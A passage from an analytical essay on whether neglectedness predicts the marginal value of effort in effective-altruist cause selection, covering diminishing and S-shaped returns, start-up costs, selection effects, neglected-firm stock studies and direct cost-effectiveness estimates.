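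Suppose a field has 100 researchers with $200,000 each, and a donor offers another $20 million. If the donor doubles everyone's budget and β is 0.32, as for articles in the natural sciences and engineering, output grows by about 25 per cent. If the donor instead hires another 100 researchers with $200,000 each, and there are plenty of good problems left, output could double. Mongeon and colleagues similarly recommend, based on their results, smaller grants to more people, because output depends mainly on the number of researchers at work. Diminishing returns to each researcher's funding are therefore a reason to add researchers, even in a field that already has many.

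A few studies have looked at larger units. Mongeon and colleagues cite one from around 1980, which found a roughly linear relation between universities' research spending and the number of papers they published in 11 fields. If papers were a good measure of progress, η would be close to 0, and the size of a field would hardly matter. But the number of scientific papers has been doubling about every 15 years, while the range of concepts in their titles and abstracts has grown only linearly. The growth in concepts fits the logarithmic rule much better, so adding people to a field may not produce new ideas at the same rate as papers.

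### A rule for when nothing else is known

The evidence for η = 1 is therefore thin, and the best defence of the rule is practical. The logarithmic assumption needs no information about how far along a field is, and it makes calculations easy. Cotton-Barratt says he uses it when he wants a quick answer, or when he doesn't know enough about a field to do better.

Suppose a single problem could take anywhere from one to 1,024 years of work, and we have no idea where in that range the answer lies. If each of the ten doublings is equally likely to contain it, then going from one year to two has a 10 per cent chance of solving the problem, and so does going from 512 to 1,024. Expected returns, judged in advance, are therefore logarithmic. The actual returns will not be, because the work achieves nothing until the problem is solved. Smooth logarithmic progress can be observed afterwards only in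 the narrower class of problems that are solved through many small contributions.

On this view, the assumption of logarithmic returns reflects our ignorance about a problem more than the problem itself. It is a reasonable place to start, but anyone who learns something specific about a field should be willing to abandon it. For example, they should expect returns to fall faster than logarithmically if they know that the easy problems are nearly finished, and more slowly if they know that a programme can expand at the same cost.

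The assumption of logarithmic returns should be dropped in cases like the COVID-19 vaccine. When the virus appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine. Under logarithmic returns, going from $1 million to $2 million would have done as much good as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, so a dollar at the lower level would have been worth 100,000 times as much as one at the higher level. But $2 million was clearly not enough to develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people, whereas $200 billion might have been. Early money can sometimes make up for this by attracting more, but governments were obviously going to spend far more than $2 million whatever the first donor did.

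## Start-up costs, thresholds and increasing returns

The first few people or dollars in a new field often achieve very little, and the vaccine is an extreme case. Early workers may have to build the knowledge and organisations that later workers will use. The benefits may arrive only when the last part is finished, or early work may be useful only if others follow. In each case returns increase at first, meaning that each new person adds more than the one before, so an almost empty field can be a poor one to join.

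### Building from nothing

In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), Saulius Šimčikas describes finding animal welfare problems that almost nobody worked on, including fish used as bait, the stocking of waters with fish, and rodents fed to pet snakes. At first he thought their neglect was an advantage, but he later decided it was also a disadvantage because a new cause has set-up costs. There is no earlier research to build on, a new organisation can hire only beginners, and its founders have to persuade people to care about a problem they have never heard of.

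He compares this with suicide hotlines. If someone found that these were very cost-effective, donors could fund existing organisations, whose staff could teach others. He therefore recommends looking for gaps within existing causes, but he calls this a minor argument. The value of learning about a new cause can outweigh it. He also warns against dismissing baitfish because nobody can see how to help them immediately, since the cause may still be promising once someone has paid the set-up costs.

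Start-up costs depend on the work done in related causes as well as on how many people already work on the problem. A commenter, MichaelStJules, expected these costs to be low for baitfish and fish stocking, because animal advocates already know how to run campaigns. Šimčikas replied that a corporate campaign needs companies that deal with the public, customers who care about animals, and a demand that would not bankrupt the company. He knew of no such companies in baitfish or fish stocking. Experience with lobbying for new laws would transfer better. Two causes that nobody works on can therefore differ a lot in how much a newcomer has to build.

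Organisations have set-up costs too. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that a charity's fifth employee can easily add more than its fourth. A larger staff can specialise, fixed costs such as legal registration use a smaller share of the budget, and an idea seems less strange once 1,000 people support it. Its example is Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. It had five staff and about 1,000 pledges, and its cost per new member was falling. The falling cost is weak evidence that each employee added more than the last, because average cost also falls when a fixed overhead is spread over more members.

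Increasing returns within organisations do not imply increasing returns across a field. A field with a headcount of 100 could consist of one large organisation or 50 pairs. The technical AI safety groups that McAleese listed average about nine staff. Groups that small may well have economies of scale still to gain, which would be a reason to expand them before founding new ones.

### Benefits that arrive at the end

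*Against neglectedness* distinguishes "distributed value" problems, where each part of the work does some good, from "clustered value" problems, where almost all the good comes when someone finishes the last part. Cooper's examples of clustered value include vaccines, cold fusion, a space elevator and, if any error would be fatal, building a safe AI. He treats the distinction as a spectrum. Eliminating an infectious disease, another of his examples, seems to fall in the middle, since each district that gets rid of the disease benefits immediately but people can stop vaccinating only after the last case.

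Cooper argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to clustered problems. On this view, people may do the easy parts first, but someone still has to do the hard parts, so every hour is equally valuable. Valuing every hour equally is a fair way to share the credit, but it does not give the marginal value of more work. If a problem is known to need 1,000 person-years, one more person-year is worth as much as the whole solution if other people will stop at 999. It is worth nothing if they will stop at 500, and apparently nothing if they will reach 1,000 anyway.

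In that last case, however, the extra work still brings the solution forward. In a reply to a comment, *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* accepts that the value of extra work can then be smooth even when everyone knows the threshold. In a field of 100 people, an extra person-year brings completion forward by a hundredth of a year, or 3.7 days. In a field of 1,000, it saves about nine hours. The time saved is again proportional to 1/R, even without diminishing returns. But the time is saved only if the rest of the field finishes the job, which is least likely in the nearly empty fields where 1/R is largest.

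### Work that pays only if others follow

Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, use two invented neighbourhoods that want the city to fix a pothole to illustrate how much the effect of one person's call can depend on how many others call. In a middle-class area, the first call to city hall gives a 40 per cent chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70 per cent and the sixth to 90 per cent. In a poor area with little political influence, 20 calls give a 1 per cent chance, 40 give 10 per cent and 60 give 90 per cent. The last 20 calls in the poor area add 80 times as much to the chance of a repair as the first 20.

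In lecture notes on the same theory, Oliver (2004) says that this kind of problem has no free riders, because other people's contributions make you more willing to join. The difficulty is the start-up costs, which a few very interested and well-resourced people have to pay. In the 1985 paper's example, 1,000 homeowners will each lose $20,000 if the local school closes, and a $100,000 legal case would certainly save it. No single homeowner would gain from paying for the whole case, but a developer about to sell 50 new houses there would lose $1 million if the school closed, and so would gain $900,000 by paying for it. Whether an empty field is a good choice can therefore depend on how much someone has to contribute.

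### Two fields on one curve

Economists often assume that total benefits follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. In an interview that Šimčikas quotes, Will MacAskill said that this curve describes causes better than diminishing returns do. He said that if nobody had ever discussed the risks of AI, people who suddenly became worried about them would not know what to do.

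The table gives an invented example, in which returns are steepest at 500 people. (The share solved is 1/(1 + e^(−(R − 500)/100)).)

| People at work | Share solved | Added by one more person, in percentage points | Marginal value relative to a field of 100 | The same under logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | 12% | 0.10 | 5.9 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.25 | 14 | 0.20 |
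| 700 | 88% | 0.10 | 5.9 | 0.14 |
| 900 | 98% | 0.018 | 1 | 0.11 |

One more person adds the same amount to a field of 100 people as to a field of 900, although under the logarithmic rule they would add nine times as much to the smaller field. They would add much more to a field of 500 than to either.

The two fields differ greatly for a funder who can pay for 400 people. Adding them to the field of 100 would raise the share solved from 1.8 to 50 per cent, an average of 0.12 percentage points per person. In the field of 900, they would add 0.004 points each, about 27 times less. MichaelStJules suggested measuring neglectedness as the percentage increase from an investment of the size being considered, which would distinguish the funder's choice from the individual's. He also warned against spreading resources too thinly. On this curve, 500 people would solve half of a problem that nobody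 else was working on, but if they split evenly between two such problems, they would solve less than 8 per cent of each.

Nobody has drawn such a curve for a real cause, and people disagree about where a field lies on it. MacAskill thought that AI safety already had the infrastructure it needed. In 2021, a commenter on Šimčikas's post placed the field at the far left of the curve, because nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous AI and papers only informed more papers. Researchers can now test their methods on models that deceive, so the field has probably moved right along the curve, partly because AI companies built those models. Another commenter noted that a curve can stay almost flat until investment is extraordinarily large.

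### Solar power and alternative proteins

Donny Feng, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most returns in practice are S-shaped and that a focus on neglectedness could lead people to underinvest in solar power. He reports that investment in renewable energy, mostly solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplied only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. He thinks solar is at the start of the steep part of the curve, where more investment lowers costs and encourages the grid connections, storage and charging stations that make solar more useful. Someone guided by neglectedness would choose geothermal energy instead.

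The 7 per cent shows only that a lot remains to be done. Even if every billion dollars bought the same generating capacity, solar would pass through 7 per cent on the way up, and its share could rise faster every year because investment was growing. *Against neglectedness* suggests that returns might fall slowly without ever increasing, because larger problems contain more sub-problems of any given difficulty. Cooper expects returns to fall much more slowly in building a robust system of global governance than in eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Solar may be a large problem of this kind. Slowly falling returns still favour spreading donors' money across several technologies, while increasing returns favour concentrating it on one.

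Falling costs are better evidence for Feng, since a dollar now buys more solar capacity than it used to, but an extra dollar does not necessarily do more to lower costs. Suppose that costs fall by a fifth whenever total output to date doubles. One more gigawatt of panels then lowers the cost by about 3 per cent in an industry that has made 10 gigawatts, and by about 0.03 per cent in one that has made 1,000. As with computer chips, whether returns increase or diminish depends on the measure. An extra dollar buys more panels than it used to, but lowers their cost by a smaller percentage. If geothermal costs fall at a similar rate with experience, a donor who wants to make clean energy cheaper has a reason to prefer geothermal. The argument about grids and storage supports solar better, but Feng does not estimate the size of that effect.

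Feng's other case is alternative proteins, such as plant-based and cultivated meat. He reports that advocates have helped secure more than $2 billion in public funding, and that companies and non-profits agree the industry has not reached its tipping point. A threshold is plausible, because many people may not switch until the products match meat on price and taste. But the tipping point is still a forecast, and an industry early on an S-curve looks much like one that will never take off, so this case does not yet show increasing returns. Feng claims only that neglectedness is not a universal measure of marginal impact, and slowly falling returns would be enough to support that. He does not claim that well-funded areas are generally better.

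### When nobody knows the threshold

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt calls the amount of work a problem needs D. When nobody knows D, expected returns can be roughly logarithmic, as they were for the problem that could take anywhere from one to 1,024 years. A small field then looks attractive again.

The wider the uncertainty about a problem's difficulty, the less likely extra work is to solve it. In the model in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, doubling the effort has a 30 per cent chance of solving the problem if its difficulty, D, could be anywhere in a tenfold range, 10 per cent for a thousandfold range and 5 per cent for a millionfold range. Someone whose best guess is that a problem needs 1,500 people might expect to solve it by expanding the field from 1,000 to 2,000, but the chance could be one in ten.

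The chance also changes as people work without success, because they rule out the easier possibilities. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, after z units of failed work the next unit succeeds with probability

1 / (z × (ln y − ln z))

where y is the highest value D could have. If y is 1,024 years of work, the next year has about a 0.9 per cent chance of success after 32 years. The chance falls to 0.27 per cent after about 377 years, then rises as the remaining possibilities run out. After 900 years it is back to about 0.9 per cent, so two unsolved problems can be equally good bets even though one has received 28 times as much work. This late rise requires a firm upper limit on D, which people rarely have. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance is then α/z, where α is a constant, and it always falls as work accumulates.

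Not knowing the threshold for a research breakthrough is a weak reply to Šimčikas's argument about set-up costs, because those costs are often predictable. If a project needs 1,000 units of routine work as well as a breakthrough of unknown difficulty, the first 1,000 units cannot complete it. Hiring and training a first team is often routine work of this kind.

### What early entrants learn and whom they attract

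A stronger reply is that early entrants find out whether a field is worth entering. Suppose everyone does one unit of good a year in their present work, and an empty field has a 10 per cent chance of letting each person do two. Someone who spends a year finding out gives up one unit. If 100 people would move to the field on learning that it was better, the expected gain is 10 units a year. If only the investigator would move, it is 0.1 units a year, which takes ten years to make up for the lost unit. The information is therefore most valuable when many people outside the field would act on it.

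It can be hard to learn much from a first attempt, however, because a failure may mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who can try many approaches but does not know which are valid or how hard the problem is. For example, suppose an approach has an even chance of being valid and the problem has an even chance of being easy. Within a year, a valid approach succeeds 80 per cent of the time on an easy problem and 10 per cent of the time on a hard one. After a failed year, someone who knew the problem was easy would lower the chance that the approach is valid to 17 per cent. Someone who did not know would lower it only to 35 per cent, but would also become more pessimistic about every untried approach, because the problem is now more likely to be hard.

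Wu shows that the best strategy in this situation is to alternate between new approaches and ones abandoned earlier, although someone who knew the difficulty would never return to an abandoned approach. A few failed projects in a nearly empty field are therefore weak evidence against the approaches they tried, and a newcomer may benefit from trying one again.

The first people to work on a problem can also attract others. Feng suggests that money given to a little-known area may draw other donors' attention, while money given to a well-funded one is less likely to change what anyone else does. In the poor neighbourhood with the pothole, the first 20 callers alone create a 1 per cent chance of a repair. If they also had a one in five chance of inspiring 40 more calls, the overall chance would be about 19 per cent, though the later callers would deserve some of the credit.

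How many people follow someone into a neglected problem depends on the problem. Šimčikas suspects that some long-neglected problems, such as insect suffering, appeal to only a few types of people. Someone who starts working on insect suffering can probably expect fewer followers than someone who starts on an equally neglected problem that most people would care about once they heard of it.

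## Why a crowded area can still have high marginal value

People choose a field partly for the good they expect to do there, so a field may be large because work in it does a lot of good. If they share our values and judge well, they will fill the best areas first, until it no longer matters which area the next person joins.

### When everyone chooses well

Imagine 110 people who want to do as much good as possible and can work in either of two areas. With R people, area A produces a benefit of 100 ln R and area B a benefit of 10 ln R, so one more person adds 100/R in A and 10/R in B. People move to the area where they can add more until A has ten times as many people as B, which means 100 in A and 10 in B. One more person then adds 100/100 = 1 in A and 10/10 = 1 in B.

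Area A has ten times as many people as area B, so B is ten times as neglected by headcount, but a newcomer adds the same value in either. The full ITN formula gives the correct result only if the person using it already knows that doubling the effort in A is worth ten times as much as doubling it in B.

A third area, C, has a benefit of only 0.5 ln(1 + R). The first person there would add about 0.35, so nobody works in it. C is completely neglected, yet it has the lowest marginal value of the three. Headcount is unrelated to marginal value across the two occupied areas, and when C is included, marginal value tends to be higher where there are more people.

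The larger area can even be the better choice. If people respond too weakly to differences in merit, they might divide in proportion to the square root of merit, with about 84 in A and 26 in B. One more person then adds 1.2 in A and 0.38 in B, so A is still short of workers despite being more crowded.

Few real groups choose as well as the 110 people do. The closest are probably donors choosing among GiveWell's recommended charities, or effective altruists choosing among the movement's favourite causes.

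### Merit that other people can see

*Is Neglectedness a Strong Predictor of Marginal Impact?* covers the cases in between with a simple model. An area's benefit is (P + u) ln R. P is the merit we know about, meaning our own estimate of the area's importance and tractability. The other term, u, is merit we don't know about, which can be positive or negative and averages zero. The marginal value is then

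(P + u) / R

If other people's choices are unrelated to u, our best guess of u is zero whatever the size of the field, and the expected marginal value is P/R. Counts then work as their users hope. But if other people can see some of u and act on it, u is probably positive for a large field and negative for a small one. Our best guess of the numerator should then rise with R, which offsets some or all of the division by R.

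Suppose areas A and B look equally valuable to us, with P = 55 for each, but u, the part of their value we can't see, is +45 for A and −45 for B. Their true values are then 100 and 10. The other 110 people know this, so 100 of them work in A and 10 in B. If marginal value is an area's value divided by the number of people in it, it is 1 in both. But we would estimate it as 55/100 = 0.55 in A and 55/10 = 5.5 in B, and wrongly conclude that one more person would add ten times as much in B.

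How much this matters depends on how often other people know an area's merit when we don't. In the next example, an area's merit is either 100 or 10, with equal probability, and we can't tell which. In some areas, other people know the merit and supply 100 workers if it is 100 and 10 if it is 10. The other areas get 100 or 10 workers by chance.

| Share of areas whose size follows merit | Expected marginal value with 10 workers | Expected marginal value with 100 workers | Advantage of the smaller field |
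|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 0.55 | 10 times |
| 50% | 3.25 | 0.78 | 4.2 times |
| 90% | 1.45 | 0.96 | 1.5 times |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | None |

Comparing only areas that we rate as equally important and tractable doesn't avoid the problem. The areas in the table already look the same to us. Matching areas on P removes differences in the merit we know about but leaves differences in u, which other people's choices reveal. To correct for u, we would have to mark down a small field's merit only because the field is small.

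If other people choose well, small fields should on average have lower solvability scores. The essay found little sign of this pattern in the scores that 80,000 Hours gave to problems at the time. Solvability was nearly constant across the problems, so neglectedness strongly influenced the totals.

When many people choose to work in a field, their choice is evidence of its merit, though someone who is sure that they know nothing he or she doesn't can ignore it. A thousand people who followed one another into a fashionable field provide much less evidence than a thousand who each judged it independently.

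### Neglect for a reason unrelated to value

It therefore helps to know why a field is small. Suppose that in the same two areas, B is now just as good as A by our values, with a benefit of 100 ln R in each, but the other 110 people care only a tenth as much about what B produces. They still divide 100 to 10, because they are still acting on marginal values of 100/R and 10/R. By our values, however, one more person now adds 1 in A and 10 in B. The headcounts are the same as before, but this time the smaller area is the better one to join.

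The essay's remedy is to look for differences of this kind. In its model, the neglectedness of an area is

1/R = f(ΔV) + v

where ΔV is the difference between other people's values and ours, f gives the neglectedness we would predict from that difference alone, and v covers everything else that affects the size of the field, including what other people know about its merit. The essay recommends comparing areas by f(ΔV) instead of by 1/R, which leaves out the part of the count that might reflect hidden merit. Each unit of predicted neglectedness is then worth P, the same as if funders had allocated their money at random. This works only if the difference in values is itself unrelated to u.

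The idea predates the model. *Neglectedness and impact*, published by 80,000 Hours in January 2014, argued that if you care about an outcome K times more than society does, you should expect about K times the return from working on it, all else being equal. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Neglectedness* page attributes the piece to Paul Christiano.

In his example, society values a basket of ordinary goods as much as ten units of reduced animal suffering, while you value the basket as much as one unit. If people spend according to their values, the basket and the ten units will cost about the same at the margin, say $100. Your $100 can buy either the basket or ten units that are each worth a basket to you. Buying the units gets you ten times as much by your own standards, so K is 10.

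This argument doesn't use a headcount, and its answer doesn't depend on how quickly returns diminish. If marginal value falls with the square root of resources instead of in proportion to them, other people who care a tenth as much about B will leave it with a hundredth of A's workers. Someone using 1/R would then expect B to have a hundredfold advantage, but it would still be tenfold.

The argument has limits, and 80,000 Hours sets out several:

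- The relevant comparison is with the marginal investor, the person who cares least about the cause but still finds it worth funding. If that person cares about animals as much as you do, your K is 1, however indifferent everyone else may be.
- It covers opportunities that society almost takes. If society has never seriously considered an opportunity, it could be arbitrarily bad.
- It breaks down when people disagree about costs as well as benefits. Society might be indifferent to a new regulation that you consider very valuable, and the formula would then imply an infinite return.

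K is also hard to measure. One suggestion is to infer how much society should care about a problem from what it pays elsewhere to prevent the same harms. For a disaster that would kill a thousand people and destroy $1 billion of property, one could use what people normally pay to save lives and protect buildings. In 2014, 80,000 Hours was unsure how much weight the whole consideration deserved.

Problems can also be neglected for harmless reasons other than differences in values. In *Resources for finding neglected scientific problems (beyond EA)?*, a Forum thread from August 2026, John Salter suggests looking for problems that people avoid because they are boring or low-status, and for problems that affect only the powerless, such as animals or people in extreme poverty. He also suggests problems where a permanent solution would threaten a profitable recurring one. For example, he argues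 that the makers of Ozempic would not sell a one-shot vaccine with the same effect. This last reason for neglect is less convincing, because a rival company with no such drug to protect would have a strong incentive to sell the vaccine.

Some fields seem to lack any reason of this kind. A breakthrough in forecasting or in preventing wars would bring a political scientist prestige, and governments would want to use it. If few people make progress despite those rewards, the most likely explanation is that the problems are very hard. They may still be worth working on for reasons other than neglectedness.

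These reasons can also overlap with hidden differences in merit. A disease that affects only very poor people may lack researchers because its victims cannot pay for a cure, and it may also be harder to treat if they live far from any clinic. Knowing a harmless reason for neglect makes the count more informative, but someone still has to check that the reason explains most of the gap.

### Whether other people do choose well

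The strongest defence of the criterion is that most people who give money or choose careers are not trying to do the most good. Donors support causes that have touched their own families, and researchers follow grants and prestige. To the extent that this is true, real fields resemble the upper rows of the table. A commenter on the 2018 essay argued along these lines that effective altruism was still small and unusual compared with the rest of the world, and that much of its work consisted of taking good opportunities that others had left.

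The same commenter argued that exceptional opportunities cannot stay exceptional at a very large scale. It may sometimes be possible to save a life for $100, but nobody could spend $1 trillion at that price, because there are not 10 billion people to save. A crowded field can still offer good returns, but probably not the most extreme ones.

The commenter also argued from experience that effective altruists had used neglectedness with some success, and that in practice they had looked at the reasons for neglect as well as the amount. The essay's author replied that this could be very important evidence and asked for details. Other defenders say that factory farming, lead poisoning and AI safety got little attention before effective altruists took them up.

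These cases are encouraging, but they can't show how often the criterion works unless we also count the neglected problems on which people made no progress. It is also easy to call a success neglected afterwards. One of the criterion's supporters could not think of a good intervention that wasn't neglected, but another pointed out that every neglected field is part of a larger one that isn't. Scientific research receives over $2 trillion a year, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme supported Nobel Prize-winning work on designing proteins. A critic can count that as a success in a crowded field, while a defender can say it came from a neglected part of that field.

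### A test from the stock market

Nobody has tested systematically whether small causes offer higher marginal value. Financial economists have asked a similar question about shares, where they can count the analysts who follow each company and measure what investors earn.

*Giraffes, Institutions and Neglected Firms* (Arbel, Carvell and Strebel, 1983) studied 510 companies over ten years and found that shares that large institutions neglected did significantly better than shares they held widely. Small companies tend to have both fewer institutional investors and higher returns, but medium-sized neglected companies did well too. A related study of large American companies found that the most neglected shares returned an average of 16.4 per cent a year from 1970 to 1979, against 9.4 per cent for the most closely followed.

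The pattern did not last. In *Is There a Neglected-Firm Effect?*, Beard and Sias (1997) found no evidence of a premium for neglect when they compared companies of similar market value in a larger and more recent sample. They concluded that anyone who had tried to profit from such a premium over the previous 14 years had probably been disappointed.

Andrikopoulos and Zheng (2023), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Neglected Firm Effect*, examined 313 companies in London and 313 in Malaysia from 2006 to 2018, using successive five-year windows. In Malaysia, each additional analyst was associated with a monthly return 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points lower, in every window. In London, more analysts were associated with higher returns in the earlier windows and lower returns in most of the later ones. Andrikopoulos and Zheng link some of the changes to events that put Britain in the news, such as the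 2012 Olympics and an earthquake in 2018, but the link seems speculative.

The study also compares each company mainly with itself at other times, so it does not directly test whether obscure companies outperform famous ones. It cites earlier research showing that analysts tend to start covering companies they already view favourably, so analysts, like the 110 workers, do not choose at random.

Shares are only loosely comparable to causes, because an investor's return differs from the value of one more analyst, and causes have no close equivalent of share prices. If a neglected share is cheap, anyone who notices can make money by buying it, which helps push its price up. Nobody earns a similar profit by filling a gap in malaria research. Neglected opportunities should therefore last longer among causes than among shares, and a null result for American shares is only weak evidence against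 neglectedness as a guide to doing good. The study still shows that a link between neglect and returns can hold in one place and decade and fail in another.

### Empty corners of busy fields

A field's total headcount doesn't show how people are distributed across its subproblems. Suppose a field of 1,000 people has ten equally valuable subproblems, each with logarithmic returns. If nine of them have 110 people each, the tenth has only 10. One more person would add 11 times as much value to the tenth as to any of the others. They would add the same amount to an equally valuable subproblem with 10 people in a field of 100.

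*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors, 2023) argues that people should therefore count the resources behind each solution instead of each problem. Its example is nuclear war. Governments and donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year trying to prevent it, but very little on how to feed people afterwards, when smoke could block the sunlight that crops need. A commenter noted that every success in preventing nuclear war makes emergency food less likely to be useful.

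Linsefors's other example was mistaken. She wrote that preserving rainforests was one of the most effective responses to climate change and that only a few organisations worked on it. A commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions of this kind. Outsiders can easily mistake a crowded area for a neglected one, and this becomes more likely as areas get smaller and the people and money in them get harder to count.

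Another commenter gave a reason to be wary of a solution even when nobody else is working on it. If thousands of people work on a problem and none of them use a particular solution, they may have considered and rejected it. This is the selection argument again, and it is stronger in a busy field because more people there can judge the solution. The commenter worked with aptamers, molecules that bind to specific targets. A company that makes aptamer sensors has almost no competition from other aptamer sensors but a great deal from every other kind of laboratory test.

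Work in AI safety is also spread unevenly. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by the research group Arb, lists 57 outputs from a year of attacking current models to see what they do. It lists only two for Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that model the world without pursuing goals of their own. The survey also estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on improving models by repeatedly adjusting their output, which would be nearly as many people as McAleese counted in the whole technical field.

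The gap between 57 papers and 2 justifies a closer look at Scientist AI, but little else. Attacking a model may take a few weeks, while designing a new kind of system may take years, so paper counts are a poor way to compare effort between the two. The lists also contain errors, as one reader found three entries under another approach whose titles matched no real publication.

### Where to draw the line

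People can make almost anything look neglected by dividing a field into smaller areas. A commenter on Linsefors' essay imagined a programme that pays cash to a billion people. The payments to one town of 1,000 people are a million times more neglected than the whole programme, but they also do a millionth of the good. An assessment of a smaller area must therefore reduce its scale as well as the number of people working on it.

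How neglected a cause looks also depends on what it is compared with. Climate charities look poorly funded beside universities and well funded beside charities for farmed animals. Almost every cause looks neglected beside the $15 billion a year that Americans spend on ice cream, or beside the amount that would solve the problem completely. Neither comparison helps a donor, because their money would not otherwise have gone to ice cream and they cannot fund everything. A donor who has narrowed the choice to clean energy and lower-emission farming can learn more by comparing those two.

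One proposal is that donors look to the groups at the edge of their own concern. Someone who cares about people in other countries as well as their own will usually find that those abroad are more neglected, and someone who cares about shrimp will find that few others do. This is Christiano's argument without the arithmetic, because a donor probably values these groups much more than the average donor does.

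In global poverty, the choice of area and the choice of intervention can both matter. According to a commenter on Linsefors' essay, GiveWell's figures imply that giving cash to very poor people does about 100 times as much direct good as extra consumption in rich countries, and that malaria nets do more than 1,000 times as much. If so, the larger factor, about 100, comes from helping the global poor at all, and a further factor of ten comes from choosing nets over cash. Another commenter objected that a cause with nearly $200 billion a year in official aid can hardly count as neglected. The first accepted the figure but replied that much of this money serves political goals, and that it is small beside the trillions rich countries spend on cash transfers to their own citizens.

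How finely to divide a field depends partly on the decision. A donor making a grant this year can look at individual solutions, but someone planning a 20-year career usually needs a broader category, because the best solutions will change over that time.

### Who will be working on it later

A headcount measures the size of a field today, but a newcomer's work adds to everything others will do before the problem matters most. Feng presents this as a separate argument for neglectedness. If an area has little support now, others are unlikely to fund it later, so new work there is less likely to duplicate theirs, but this argument fails if the area does attract support later.

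If one field has 100 people and grows by 50 per cent a year, while another stays at 300, the first receives about 11,300 person-years of work over ten years and the second 3,000. By headcount, the growing field is three times as neglected today. But if returns are logarithmic and depend only on the total work done by the end of the ten years, one more person-year is worth nearly four times as much in the field that stays at 300. An early start in the growing field could be worth much more than this suggests for someone who would train the people arriving later.

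The same issue arises with a single project. Suppose that nobody has run opinion polls on AI safety, but several think tanks are planning to and several funders would pay for them. A donor who funds the first poll would change very little, even though the area is empty. If there is an 80 per cent chance that someone else would have run the same poll, the donor's money buys a fifth of a poll in expectation, plus whatever the other funders do with the money they save.

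The reason people neglect a problem can help predict how long they will neglect it. They may not care about those it harms, or they may misjudge a danger to themselves. Neglect due to misjudgement is likely to end sooner, since everyone has an incentive to correct the mistake. As the threats from climate change and AI became more obvious, both attracted far more money and attention. People have no such incentive to care about farmed animals, so that field may stay small for longer. When people misjudge a problem, publicity that brings others in a few years earlier could achieve more than direct work.

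The delay before someone can contribute also matters. A student who starts a five-year PhD now will join the field in 2031. If technical AI safety keeps growing at either of the rates McAleese estimated, 21 or 28 per cent a year, it will have 2.6 or 3.4 times as many people by then, and 1/R will have fallen by the same factor.

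## Indicators proposed in place of counts

How much an extra person achieves depends on which opportunities are still open and who would otherwise take them. A headcount is only indirect evidence of either, so critics of neglectedness have proposed indicators that measure the opportunities more directly. All of these need more information than a headcount, and all can mislead.

### Estimating marginal value directly

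The simplest replacement is an estimate of how much good the next dollar or person would do. It requires evidence about what particular projects cost, how well they work and what would have happened without them. Someone with a good estimate can ignore R and the total size of the problem, and does not have to assume that returns diminish.

Britain's National Health Service will pay up to £20,000 (about $25,000) for an extra year of healthy life. GiveWell once estimated that bed nets save a child's life for about $7,500, which at the NHS's limit would buy a British patient roughly four months of healthy life. A donor can choose bed nets using those two figures, without knowing how many people work on bed nets or British health care.

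The economist Lant Pritchett tried something similar for economic research, where results are much harder to trace. He supposed that the world has 40,000 economists who each cost $150,000 a year, for a total of $300 billion over 50 years. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion in extra output. He compared this with a direct anti-poverty programme that returned $1.72 for every dollar, so $300 billion spent on it would have returned about $516 billion. Economists did better than that if all their work made China's change at least 4 percentage points more likely.

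This is a good argument that economics was worth paying for, but it gives the average value of 50 years of work, and someone choosing a career needs to know the value of the 40,001st economist. Using the average to judge the value of one more economist is the mistake that headcounts are meant to prevent.

*Should you still use the ITN framework?* recommends Fermi estimates, which break an unknown quantity into parts that people can look up or guess. One example is preventing violence against women, which several studies estimate costs about $100 per year of healthy life. Even if the true cost is ten times higher, the work would be about as good as GiveWell's top recommendations, by the essay's estimate. Readers can challenge the studies or the factor of ten more easily than a score of "somewhat tractable".

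The main weakness of direct estimates is that one bad guess can ruin them. A commenter on the essay pointed out that lowering a single probability from one in 100,000 to one in a million can turn a fantastic deal into a terrible one. The commenter preferred to keep importance, tractability and neglectedness as three separate judgements, so that no single guess could dominate. The author asked how to choose, in that case, between a problem that scores 10, 1 and 1 and one that scores 1, 2 and 2. Multiplying the scores gives 10 and 4, but comparing them factor by factor doesn't show which problem to choose.

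Direct estimates are hardest to make for research. One defender of the three-part formula said they would struggle to say what $1,000 would do for technical AI safety, but felt somewhat more confident guessing the three factors separately.

A rough alternative is to estimate the value of adding about 400 researchers similar to the present ones by taking the value of the field's work over the past year and reducing it, perhaps by half, for diminishing returns. This replaces an abstract solvability score with a judgement about papers and projects that people can read. But the 400 is itself a rough headcount, and halving the value is a guess about how fast returns fall.

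### Errors that survive in quick estimates

People who keep the three factors can at least use consistent units when multiplying them. *Should you still use the ITN framework?* criticises 80,000 Hours' profile of AI risk for measuring solvability per increase in "effort", which covered both money and skilled people, but neglectedness in dollars. Suppose that doubling a field's staff and budget together would solve 10 per cent of a problem. A donor who adds 1 per cent to the budget might conclude that the gift solves 0.1 per cent of it. That figure assumes that staff also grows by 1 per cent. If the field is short of people rather than money, the gift could achieve almost nothing.

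Another common error is to count neglect twice. If returns are logarithmic, marginal value is a/R, where a is solvability and R is the resources already committed. Someone might rate a small field as highly solvable because so few people have worked on it, and then divide by R. In the worst case they calculate a/R², and a field one-tenth the size looks 100 times better instead of 10 times.

The boundaries of a problem can also change halfway through an estimate. Someone estimating the importance of "improving institutional decision-making" might include the benefits of wiser governments, companies and courts everywhere, but count only the people who use that phrase to describe their jobs. That count would leave out the civil servants, auditors and management researchers who have worked on the same thing for decades. A similar mismatch arises when people contrast the billions that companies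 invest in AI with the small number of AI safety researchers, if the argument is about safety in general but the researcher count covers only work on catastrophic risk.

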